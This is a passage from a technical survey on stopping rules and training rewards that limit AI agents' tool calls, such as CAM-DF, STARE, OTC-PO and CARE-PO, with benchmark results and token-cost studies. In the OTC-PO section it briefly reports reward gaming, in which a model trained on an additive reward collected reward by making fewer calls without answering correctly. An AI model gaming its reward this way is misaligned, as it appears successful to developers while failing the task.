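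With accurate estimates, the one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. It never recommends a call that does not pay, because the agent could make that call and then stop. Avoiding the early stops requires comparing an immediate answer with the best way of continuing, however many calls that takes. If W_t is the value of the agent's position after t calls, then

W_t = max( V_t, E[W_{t+1}] − λc ),

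and at the last permitted call, W equals V. The calculation runs backward from the end. In the Apple Remote example, the position after both calls is worth 0.90. The position after one call is worth the larger of 0.10 and 0.85, and the starting position is worth the larger of 0.10 and 0.80, so the agent should continue.

### Choosing tools before any of them runs

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to the number of tools an agent receives at the start of a turn. Many harnesses already rank the available tools by relevance to the user's request, but a ranking does not determine how many to give the agent. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small program, CAM-DF (cost-aware marginal decision-focused stopping), to choose the cutoff.

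Each task x has a set of tools that it requires, G_x. If the harness gives the agent the set A, the payoff is

U(A, x) = 1{G_x ⊆ A} − λ Σ_{j∈A} c_j.

The first term is 1 if A contains every required tool and 0 otherwise. The second subtracts the price of every tool in A, required or not.

For each possible cutoff, CAM-DF's training data records the gap between the payoff from stopping there and the best payoff from any longer list. Suppose a task requires the first and third tools in a ranking of four, each tool costs one unit, and the price is 0.12:

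| Tools taken | Payoff | Best payoff from taking more | Gap | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | continue |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.64 | −0.76 | continue |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.64 | −0.88 | continue |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 | +0.12 | stop |

The one-step rule would select no tools here, since the first is useless without the third. Using the gap avoids this mistake because its calculation includes every longer list.

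The sign of the gap determines the right choice, and its size is the loss from choosing wrongly. In this example, stopping one tool too early loses 0.88, while taking one tool too many loses 0.12. Feng and colleagues weight each training example by the size of its gap, so the program learns more from mistakes with larger losses. They prove that the payoff a stopping rule loses on a task equals the sum of the gaps at the points where it chose wrongly.

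The weighting can reverse a decision. Suppose the program can't distinguish between ten tasks at some point in the ranking. In eight of them, the agent already has every tool it needs, and the gap is +0.12. In the other two, a tool is missing, and the gap is −0.88. Stopping is right for eight of the ten tasks, but the average gap is −0.08, so the program should continue.

CAM-DF is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It uses 39 features, including the relevance and cost of the next tool and the remaining ones. It goes down the ranked tools and stops at the first point where it estimates a greater than 50% probability that stopping is right. No tool runs during this selection, and the agent then receives the list of chosen tools.

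### When relevance is misleading

A cutoff on relevance can work well if all tools cost the same, but it can fail when costs differ. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the value of the answer at a cost of 3, another adds 0.3 at a cost of 1, the two values add up, and each unit of cost subtracts 0.25. The first tool then has a net value of -0.15 and the second 0.05, so the agent should call only the second. If relevance is measured by added value, any cutoff low enough to include the second tool also includes the first.

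| Choice | Value | Price paid | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools | 0.9 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Only the more valuable tool | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Only the cheaper tool | 0.3 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to call only the lower-cost tool. A cutoff on value can't select it alone, because any cutoff low enough to admit it also admits the higher-cost tool, which has more value. Dividing value by cost gives 0.3 for the lower-cost tool and 0.2 for the higher-cost one, and only 0.3 exceeds the minimum value required per unit of cost.

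CAM-DF could not make the best choice here either, because it has to take tools in ranked order. The best it could do is take neither. Feng and colleagues tried ranking by relevance per unit of cost instead, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench Retail. This was not significantly better at any combination of price and costs they tested, and it was worse when both the price and the differences in cost were greatest. On another benchmark, with partial credit for finding some of the required tools, a rule that could skip expensive tools did beat their method under those conditions.

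### Results for CAM-DF

The main test used 67 τ-bench Retail tasks with seven tools for looking up information. These are the average payoffs at a price of 0.12:

| Method | Equal costs | Unequal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tools for every task | 0.277 | 0.219 |
| Cutoff on relevance | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| Cutoff on relevance per unit of cost | 0.376 | 0.293 |
| Predicting whether the tools so far are enough | 0.352 | 0.281 |
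| CAM-DF | 0.400 | 0.331 |
| Best cutoff in hindsight | 0.513 | 0.450 |

CAM-DF's lead over the fixed number and the prediction method is too large to be chance, but its lead over the two simple cutoffs could be. At a price of 0.20 and with costs spread more widely, it clearly beat both cutoffs, by 0.147 and 0.109, but a fixed number of tools did about as well. Feng and colleagues set the tool costs themselves, which before scaling ranged from 0.5 for a calculator to 2.0 for a product lookup, so the payoffs do not represent a real company's savings.

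The language model was much worse at this choice. Feng and colleagues gave qwen-plus the tools, their costs and the price, and let it pick its own set. Even with equal costs, it included every required tool on only 39% of tasks. Its average payoff was 0.024.

A live agent then ran with the lookup tools that CAM-DF had chosen, an average of 4.4 out of 7. It completed 45 of the 67 tasks, compared with 39 when it had all seven. When a different model played the customer, the agent completed 42 tasks with the chosen tools and 44 with all seven. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

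The live agent made about as many tool calls with the shorter list (an average of 7.0 per task) as with the full one (6.8), because it could call the same tool several times and also had tools for changing orders. CAM-DF chooses the set of tools before any of them runs, so it cannot respond to what a call returns. A shorter list leaves fewer tool descriptions in the context and gives the agent access to less private data, but it does not determine how many calls the agent makes.

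Removing one required tool did reduce the number of calls, from 6.6 to 5.0, but success fell from 67% to 24%.

### Learning when to stop a search

Other methods decide after each result whether to make another call. *Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) trains a controller for systems that answer a question through repeated rounds of retrieval. In each round, the system writes a query, fetches a document and records a partial answer. The controller, a small separate language model, reads the question and the documents fetched so far, then estimates how good an answer would be now and how good it could be if the system continued.

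To get training data, Park and colleagues ran the system for all ten rounds on each question. They then had it answer eight times from the evidence available at each earlier round and scored the answers. Suppose the scores after four successive rounds are 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. After round one, stopping scores 0.2 and continuing can reach 0.9, so the controller learns to continue even though round two adds nothing. After round three, stopping is better because the fourth document makes the answer worse. During training, the controller's predictions gradually replace part of the recorded later scores in its targets, which makes the targets less noisy.

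The table compares this controller with a fixed ten rounds and with a prompt asking the model when to stop. It gives the share of exactly correct answers, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Stopping rule | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 34.5% (10.0) | 64.9% (10.0) |
| Model decides when prompted | 34.2% (7.6) | 64.9% (5.0) |
| Stop-RAG | 36.8% (8.6) | 68.2% (5.1) |

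On 2WikiMultihopQA, the controller used almost the same number of rounds as the prompted model and scored 3.3 points higher, so the improvement must come from distributing the rounds better among the questions. With 1,000 test questions per benchmark, part of a gain of two or three points could be chance. With a different retrieval system, whose model had been trained to expect a fixed number of rounds, Stop-RAG gained less than a point on these two benchmarks and scored slightly lower on HotpotQA.

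Stop-RAG does not penalize each additional round. It counts an extra document against continuing only if the document makes the answer worse, so the controller can favor a long search for a tiny improvement. An operator who wants to limit spending would have to subtract a penalty for each round from the value of continuing.

### Hindsight in the training labels

The labels for Stop-RAG and CAM-DF both use the best later result, which can overstate the value of continuing. For example, if an agent's answer after each of ten further calls has an independent 50% chance of being right, at least one answer will almost certainly be right, so the label for continuing is close to 1. But an agent that cannot tell which answer is right will still succeed only half the time, so the ten calls will not have improved its accuracy.

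Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, raise this objection and use a different label. Their system works with agents that answer multiple-choice questions about long videos by calling tools to view parts of them. If the agent stops at step t, its loss is

ℓ_t = 1[answer wrong] + 0.1 × (tokens used) / S,

where S is the average number of tokens in an ordinary run, about 64,000. At this price, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 10% of an ordinary run's tokens.

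The label is the loss from stopping now minus the loss from continuing until the current stopping rule ends the run. Suppose the agent has used 20,000 tokens and the rule would stop it at 50,000. If its answer is already right and would stay right, the loss is 0.031 for stopping now and 0.078 for continuing, so the label is −0.047, which favors stopping. If the answer is wrong now but would be right later, the label is about +0.95, which favors continuing.

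Du and colleagues start with a rule that never stops the run and train a set of decision trees to predict these labels. The new rule stops the run wherever the trees predict a label of zero or below. They recalculate the labels under this new rule and repeat the process, three times in all. The trees use 17 features of the run so far, such as how quickly its token use has grown and how long ago it last recorded something relevant to the question. Each decision takes about 3 milliseconds and requires no model call.

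### Separating the stop from the answer

When STARE stops an agent, it also changes how the agent answers. The agent would normally answer from its written notes. STARE instead goes back to the moments in the video that the notes mention and shows the frames to the same model again. Du and colleagues tested two agents with three models on three benchmarks, and average accuracy rose from 49.2% to 58.3% with 58.5% fewer tokens. Their other tests show how much of this comes from stopping:

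| When the run stops | Answer from notes | Tokens | Answer from frames | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent chooses | 49.2% | 100% | 59.7% | 112% |
| After a tuned number of rounds | 48.0% | 40% | 55.8% | 46% |
| When STARE chooses | 46.6% | 34% | 58.3% | 42% |

The gain in accuracy comes from looking at the frames again. With that step in place, STARE's stopping rule lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points and cuts token use from 112% of an ordinary run to 42%. Under STARE's own weighting, 1.5 points of accuracy are equivalent to 15% of a run's tokens, so the saving outweighs the loss.

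When the agent answered from its notes, stopping after a tuned number of rounds worked slightly better than STARE for a similar number of tokens. It was 1.4 points more accurate and used additional tokens equal to 6% of an ordinary run's total. Du and colleagues trained STARE's stopping rule for answers from frames, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The comparison also shows that the right time to stop depends on how the agent will use its evidence, since an agent that can recheck the video can stop with rougher notes.

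### A threshold on recent results

Both controllers estimate what lies ahead. The rule in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, which stops after several low-scoring results in a row, looks back instead. The score, called "information utility", is a weighted average of two parts:

U = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness.

Novelty is high when the retrieved passages differ from those the agent has already found. Effectiveness measures how much the newly read text raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The threshold on U sets the minimum benefit required of a search, but it does not change with the search's cost.

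The main version of the rule works only in training, because measuring effectiveness requires the correct answer. Its messages to stop or continue become less frequent until the model searches without them. A small model trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 1.6 searches on Natural Questions and 2.4 on HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact. When trained without these messages, it averaged 2.0 and 1.8.

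The study then tested the trained model's stopping points directly, by forcing one more search or removing the last one:

| Benchmark | Model's own stopping point | One search more | One search fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

On average, the model's last search raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points, and one more would have lowered it by about 2. The model therefore stopped at a sensible point on average, although another search may have helped on some questions.

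### Estimating a gain before the call

In training, researchers can compare stopping with continuing because they have complete runs. A controller that only ends runs doesn't change the steps before the end, so one recorded run shows the outcome of stopping at any point along it. When an agent is in use, its controller has only the run so far. It has to use similar past runs to estimate the gain from another call, and the next result may be very different from theirs. Wu and colleagues met the same difficulty, as their probes were much better at predicting whether a model needed help than whether a search would provide it.

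With equal costs, CAM-DF's payoff was 0.400, compared with 0.513 for the best cutoff chosen in hindsight. The difference was due entirely to this uncertainty about which tools each task required. The estimates also depend on accurate training labels. When Feng and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels that marked a tool as required or not, CAM-DF's payoff fell to 0.263, below the 0.325 of the simple cutoff on relevance per unit of cost.

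Du and colleagues trained STARE's stopping rule on a single combination of agent, model and benchmark, then used it unchanged in 17 others. Together with the second look at the frames, the rule improved accuracy and saved tokens in all 17, so at least some signs that further searching won't help are common to different agents.

Small gains remain hard to estimate. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, an agent has to distinguish a gain of 0.06, which justifies the call, from one of 0.03, which doesn't. To measure a gain of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, a researcher would need about 3,500 runs that stop before the call and 3,500 that stop after it. An agent has to estimate the gain for a single question, before seeing the call's result.

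## Training agents to make fewer calls

A controller such as STARE ends a run from outside the model. Developers can also train the model itself to make fewer calls. SMART did this by training models to imitate worked solutions, but many agents now learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. The number of calls those agents learn to make depends on what the reward includes.

### Rewarding only the answer

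A common reward gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one, however many calls the run took. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* shows the effect of this reward on three sizes of Qwen2.5 trained to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. The models could take up to 16 turns of tool calls per problem, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 2.2 turns to 6.8 during training.

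Such a reward does not penalize calls, so λ is zero in the one-step rule. A call is then worth making even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only one in ten thousand.

Some of the extra calls may well have helped. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.4% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, before training and 40.0% after. To see how many calls the trained model could do without, the researchers continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Across three sets of problems, the average fell from 5.1 turns to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. In the appendix, tests that varied the training settings showed much smaller savings, with 4.7 to 5.1 calls remaining, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

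### How GRPO compares runs

Most of the training methods in this section build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same question several times and training compares the attempts. Run i receives a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps of runs with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat those of runs with a negative one.

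Suppose two runs answer correctly after 6 and 9 calls, and two answer wrongly after 1 and 2. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the correct runs get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes every step of the two long runs more likely, including any wasted calls. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, point out that a single reward for the whole run cannot identify which calls helped or penalize those that didn't. If all four runs are correct, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor a run with two calls over one with nine.

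The number of calls tends to grow when longer runs succeed more often, and nothing in the reward counteracts this growth. But in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question. It made 3 to 5 calls only if an earlier stage of training had rewarded tool use directly.

*ASTRA* (2026) shows that the choice of reward can greatly raise or lower the number of turns an agent takes. Rewarding the agent only for how many parts of a task it completed made the number of turns rise until training broke down. The number dropped sharply when the reward was based only on the share of calls that were useful. A reward combining the two kept training stable.

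### OTC-PO and its moving target

An early method for rewarding correct answers that take fewer calls is OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More ! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. They assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls for each question. Nobody knows this number, so they estimate it as n, the fewest calls in any correct run the model has produced for that question so far. A correct run with m calls then earns

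sin(π · m / (m + n)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when m equals n. If n is zero, the reward is cos(π · m / (2m + c)), where c is the largest number of calls allowed. A wrong answer earns 0 in either case, because OTC-PO multiplies this term by the reward for correctness. When Wang and colleagues added the two instead, the model learned to collect reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

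The target n changes as the model changes. With a limit of four calls, the same correct run earns less each time the model finds a shorter one:

| Fewest calls in a correct run so far | Reward for 2 calls | Reward for 4 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If the model gets a question right from memory through one lucky guess, the target for that question becomes zero searches. Every later search for it lowers the reward, even if the model usually needs to search.

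Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with Search-R1, which is rewarded only for correct answers. With 7 billion parameters, Search-R1 averaged 3.28 searches on Natural Questions and got 44.9% right. A variant of OTC-PO without a target, whose reward shrinks with each additional call, averaged 1.04 searches and got 44.6% right. The 3-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy with this variant, falling from 40.3% to 35.5%. With the moving target, both sizes searched less than a GRPO-trained Search-R1 and got more questions right on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the reward may not account for the whole reduction in searches.

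*AdaTIR* (2026) argues that OTC-PO sacrifices accuracy, citing a 14.2% relative drop in mathematics, from 23.3% to 20.0%. The test set had 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims using visual tools, found that adding OTC-PO's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two benchmarks while reducing calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim.

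### Three kinds of waste

CARE-PO, by Ye and colleagues, replaces the moving target with a budget fixed before training. To decide what the reward should penalize, they examined 221 runs by the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Its tasks can require many steps of web search, file reading and calculation.

A judge model marked the calls in each run that the agent could have skipped or merged with a neighboring call. It found at least one in 183 of the 221 runs (83%), and those runs averaged 5.7 removable calls. Altogether, 68% of calls were removable. The judge had access to the complete run, so these calls were unnecessary in hindsight.

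Ye and colleagues sorted the waste in the 183 runs into three kinds, which often occurred together:

| Kind of waste | Runs containing it | Share of those runs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that bring nothing new | 166 | 42.2% |
| Calls that repeat an earlier one | 116 | 68.1% |
| Evidence the agent saw a lead to but never obtained | 76 | 73.7% |

As with long search runs, the high error rates do not show that the waste caused the errors.

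In one run of 20 calls, the search results linked six times to a World Bank table with the relevant figures. The agent never opened the table and kept searching elsewhere until it reached the cap without an answer. Only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. A penalty on the number of calls would lower this run's score but would give the model no information about the table it missed.

### The CARE-PO reward

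The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

R = [C + (1 − C) · b · E] × [1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u))].

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. E is the share of the required evidence that appears in the agent's tool results, and b sets the partial credit for a wrong answer that gathered some of it. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0, so the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The constant γ controls its steepness, and u is the cost of the run:

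u = (calls + exact repeats) / budget + (1 − E).

A repeated call therefore counts twice, and missing half the evidence costs as much as spending half the budget.

Suppose a task has a budget of five calls and a steepness of 1, and the agent finds all the evidence without repeating a call. With two calls, u is 0.4 and the factor is 1 + 0.5 · tanh(0.6), or about 1.27. The factor is 1 with five calls and about 0.62 with ten. An agent can exceed the budget, but it gains by using fewer calls, even when it is already under budget.

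The reward for two calls also depends on how much of the evidence the agent finds, so it can be lower than 1.27. If the agent finds only half of the evidence but still answers correctly, u rises to 0.9 and the factor falls to 1.05. If it answers correctly without any calls, it has found no evidence, so u is 1 and it earns 1, whereas OTC-PO would give that answer the maximum reward. CARE-PO would even give a higher reward for using two calls to look up something the model already knows than for answering directly, which is tool overuse by SMART's definition. This is less likely to matter in CARE-PO's training tasks, because each requires the agent to retrieve at least two pieces of evidence.

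A wrong answer always scores lower than a correct one. The largest value of b is 0.30, so a wrong answer scores at most 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, while a correct one scores at least 0.5. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each call would not guarantee this. With a penalty of 0.05, a correct answer worth 1 before penalties would score −0.05 after 21 calls, less than the 0 for an immediate wrong answer.

Ye and colleagues set the budgets using successful runs from MiroVerse, a public collection by MiroMind. A judge model reduced each run to the shortest chain of steps that still supported the answer. The length of this chain became the budget, and the facts it drew from tool results became the evidence checklist. They used a second prompt to check whether the budget was too low. Training used 300 tasks with budgets of 3 to 5 calls, compared with 7 to 12 calls in the original runs. A wrong budget makes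 the pressure to save calls too strong or too weak, but among runs with the same result and evidence, those with fewer calls always score higher.

### Effort tags

Ye and colleagues also trained the model to respond to two effort tags in the prompt. The low tag comes with the instruction to "stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient", and the high tag allows extra calls to check an answer or find missing evidence. Some providers offer users similar effort settings.

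Each tag has its own steepness during training: 1.5 for low and about 0.67 for high, compared with 1 when there is no tag. Near the budget, an additional call therefore costs 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high one. For the same five-call budget with full evidence, the efficiency factors are:

| Calls | Low tag | No tag | High tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
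| 7 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The high tag also gives more partial credit for evidence in runs that end with a wrong answer.

The wording of the tags explains only part of their effect. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model averaged 7.0 calls on GAIA with the low tag and 7.8 with the high one. After training, it averaged 3.4 and 4.4. When Ye and colleagues trained a version with the same penalty per call under both tags, the high tag still led to more calls than the low one, but it raised success by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.0 when the penalties differed.

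### Collapse to zero calls

Any penalty on calls risks teaching the model to make none. This happened when Ye and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model with their own implementation of OTC-PO. After step 300, it averaged 0.01 calls per run. In a longer training run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success on the training tasks also fell.

Such a collapse is possible because GRPO compares runs within a group. On questions that the model can sometimes answer from memory, a correct run without calls gets the highest reward, so training makes calls rarer. The model may then also skip calls on questions that need a tool. Once every run in a group answers without calls, the group contains no example of a helpful call from which the model could relearn tool use.

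Dividing by the standard deviation can make the problem worse. If half the runs in a group earn 1.00 and the other half 0.99, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this exaggeration of small differences as a reason for leaving out the division when training a model for the company's coding tool.

Length penalties can have a similar result. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write programs for graphics processors. A penalty on response length made one model stop writing out its reasoning within 10 training steps, and its reward also collapsed.

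CARE-PO has two defenses. First, the penalty for missing evidence lowers the reward for a correct guess, and a wrong answer without calls receives no reward. Second, CARE-PO adds a run that the model did not produce to each group of eight. This is the successful MiroVerse run from which Ye and colleagues derived the budget.

Suppose all eight of the model's runs answer wrongly without making a call. Each earns 0, so on their own they would all have zero advantage and the model would learn nothing. Suppose also that the ninth run, from MiroVerse, made ten calls on a budget of four and found all the evidence, which earns about 0.55. The average reward is then 0.06, so the eight failed runs get negative advantages and the MiroVerse run gets a positive one. Training moves the model away from guessing and toward the run that used tools.

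When most of the model's own runs succeed with few calls, the MiroVerse run scores below the average. In that case, Ye and colleagues set the MiroVerse run's advantage to zero so that training does not penalize it.

With CARE-PO, the model kept using tools at all three sizes. In the last fifth of training, between 0.3% and 2.2% of runs made no calls. OTC-PO did not collapse at 4 or 9 billion parameters either. Ye and colleagues did not test CARE-PO without the added run, so the run's contribution is unclear.

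### Results at three sizes

The table gives the success rate on GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaged over three runs, with the average number of calls in brackets. For OTC-PO at 27 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues used a version saved before the collapse.

| Model size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low tag | CARE-PO, high tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
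| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

"Untrained" means without this additional training. CARE-PO reduced calls in every case, and success rose in all but one, where it fell slightly, possibly by chance. The high tag had a higher success rate than the low tag only at 9 billion parameters. The two tags did equally well at 4 billion, and the low tag did better at 27 billion. Choosing the high tag therefore leads to more calls but doesn't reliably produce more correct answers.

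Stating a budget in the prompt did not work as a substitute for training. With a budget, the 9-billion-parameter model made 8.5 calls, slightly more than without one, and its success rate fell to 35.4%.

More than half of the reduction in calls at 9 billion parameters came from runs that had used up the cap of 20 calls. With the low tag, these fell from 15.6% of runs to 1.4%, and nearly all of them had ended in wrong answers. The judge model classified 58% of the calls that training removed as repeats, 20% as returning no new information and 21% as necessary. A harness that detects repeated calls might therefore achieve part of the same reduction without training.

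Training also shortened successful runs. The model answered 37 questions correctly in every run, both before training and afterwards with the low tag. On these questions, calls fell by 57.5%. In one task, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model found the right clinical trial with its first search and opened the page with its second call. It then repeated the search for the trial's identifier several times and used three Python calls to look for a field name. It answered correctly after 15 calls, while the trained model needed 3 with the low tag and 7 with the high tag.

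With the low tag, the 9-billion-parameter model made 59% fewer calls than before training and read 67% fewer tokens, 34,600 per question instead of 104,400. Tokens fell by more than calls did because the model rereads its history at every step.

### When training removes necessary calls

GAIA runs contained many calls that could be removed, but most questions on four other benchmarks require only two linked facts. With either tag, the trained 9-billion-parameter model did worse on these benchmarks than the untrained one. Its success rate on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and to 70.4% with the high tag. Across the four benchmarks, the model with the low tag made 23% as many calls as it had before training, so training had evidently removed calls needed to answer the questions.

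The other sizes kept more of their calls and did better. With the low tag, the 27-billion-parameter model made 35% as many calls as before and the 4-billion model made 48% as many, and neither did significantly worse on any of the four benchmarks. With the high tag, the 4-billion model improved significantly on three of them.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, OTC-PO reduced calls on HotpotQA from 2.9 to 0.8, but success fell from 45.2% to 30.6%. CARE-PO's low tag kept success at 44.8% with 1.3 calls. At 9 billion parameters, however, OTC-PO had the best combined score for success and number of calls on all four benchmarks. A fixed budget does not by itself prevent a model from learning to search too little, especially when new questions differ from those in training.

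CARE-PO also requires every training task to have a successful run and an answer that a program can grade. Ye and colleagues tested it only on question answering with Qwen3.5 models, so its effect on longer work such as programming is unknown.

### Penalizing calls mainly on easy questions

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the penalty depend on how often the model succeeds. Their method, EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization), runs the model 16 times on each question and disables the tools in at least two of those runs. Without the tool-free runs, training might never show that the model could have answered by itself.

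EAPO multiplies the reward of each run by

d + (1 − d) · e^−(m − n),

where d is the share of the 16 runs that failed, m is the number of calls in this run and n is the fewest calls in any correct one. Suppose the model can answer without tools, so n is zero, and a correct run made two calls. If 14 of the 16 runs succeeded, the run keeps only 24% of its reward. If only 2 succeeded, it keeps 89%, because a low success rate suggests that the question is hard and the model should still explore.

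The target n still comes from the model's own runs, as in OTC-PO, but it matters less when the model usually fails. *AdaTIR* also adjusts its reward for difficulty. It reports 44% fewer calls and a gain of 6.6 points on AIME 2024, which is two more correct answers on 30 problems.

With Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO made 18% fewer calls than ordinary GRPO across nine benchmarks and scored higher on average. All of the reduction came from questions that required searching, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. Calls on mathematics questions rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

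EAPO was particularly weak at correcting overuse on GSM8K's school math problems, even though its penalty should be strongest on easy questions like these. Qwen2.5-7B solves 90.2% of them without tools, yet it still made 1.01 calls per problem after EAPO training, compared with 1.08 after ordinary GRPO. The penalty had a clear effect on HotpotQA, where the model trained without it made 3.49 calls instead of 1.99 and scored about 3 points lower. Chen and colleagues did not compare EAPO directly with OTC-PO.

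### What AI companies report

Some companies have described similar rewards for models they offer to users. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher*, an account of how the company trained its research agent, gives step i of a correct run with T steps the reward

r · γ^(T − i),

where r is the reward for the final answer and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The early steps of a long run therefore earn less than those of a short one. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a five-step run would earn 81% of r, and the first step of a 20-step run 38%. This needs no estimate of how many calls the question requires, but it also discounts the early steps on questions that do require a long run.

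Cursor uses a penalty that grows more slowly as a run gets longer. It adds up the number of calls and turns and several kinds of tokens, each with its own weight, to get a measure of effort x, and then subtracts

((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

from the reward. The constants k and q control the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth about 0.10. An unnecessary call thus costs much more on a task that takes a few calls than on one that takes hundreds. Cursor reports that the model learned to make several calls in parallel, but gives no figures for how much the penalty changed the number of calls.

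MiniMax says that training encouraged its M2.5 model to reason efficiently and break tasks into steps well. On SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 took an average of 22.8 minutes per task, while the earlier M2.1 took 31.3. Tokens per task fell only from 3.72 million to 3.52 million. MiniMax attributes the shorter time partly to parallel tool calls, so an agent can become much faster while using almost as many tokens.

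OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published little about whether the number of tool calls affects the reward in training. When their agents start making more or fewer calls, users cannot tell whether the cause is the reward, the prompt or the harness.

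## How coding agents spend tokens on the same tasks

Outsiders can measure how many tokens a model uses in finished runs even when they don't know how it was trained. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times each, for about 16,000 runs. The models, all run in the open-source harness OpenHands, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. The study counts tokens, but these closely track the number of tool calls, because each round consists of one model reply and the tool call that follows it.

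### Where the tokens go

On average, a repair took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the model rereads its history in every round.

Bai and colleagues also broke down the costs for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent spent 30% of its rounds exploring the code, 34% fixing it, 17% testing the fix, and the rest on setup and closing summaries. In every phase, rereading cached history used the most tokens and cost the most money, even though cached tokens are discounted. In one 31-round run, the cost of rereading rose slowly and steadily, while jumps in spending came from rounds in which the agent wrote a script or a summary, opened a new file, or ran tests that returned a long log.

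Output can cost more than input even when it makes up a small share of the tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured Kimi K3 and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. The cache served 96.3% of the input, and the provider's prices made output comparatively expensive.

Coding agents also send models far more tokens than they receive in everyday work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, examined 3.1 million requests that coding agents sent to models for engineers at the software company JetBrains. The median request sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. But trimming this input can raise the bill. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised it by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what was missing.

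### How much repeated runs differ

When the same model repeated the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, on average. Bai and colleagues report a difference as large as 30-fold between runs of one task, but differences that large should be rare. Expensive tasks also varied most from run to run.

Smékal reports a spread in cost of 1.34 for Kimi K3, from 15 repeats of each combination of task, description and thinking effort. This is a geometric standard deviation, so it is not comparable with a ratio of the most expensive run to the cheapest. If a typical run costs $1.00 and the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of runs cost between $0.75 and $1.34.

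The ratio between the extremes also depends on the number of repeats, since more runs give more chances of an unusual one. For n runs with a geometric standard deviation g, the typical ratio is

g^(d_n),

where d_n is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of n draws from a bell curve. This makes it possible to compare Smékal's figure with two others. One is from Bai and colleagues. The other is from Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, who ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, each in two versions of the code, with ten repeats per version.

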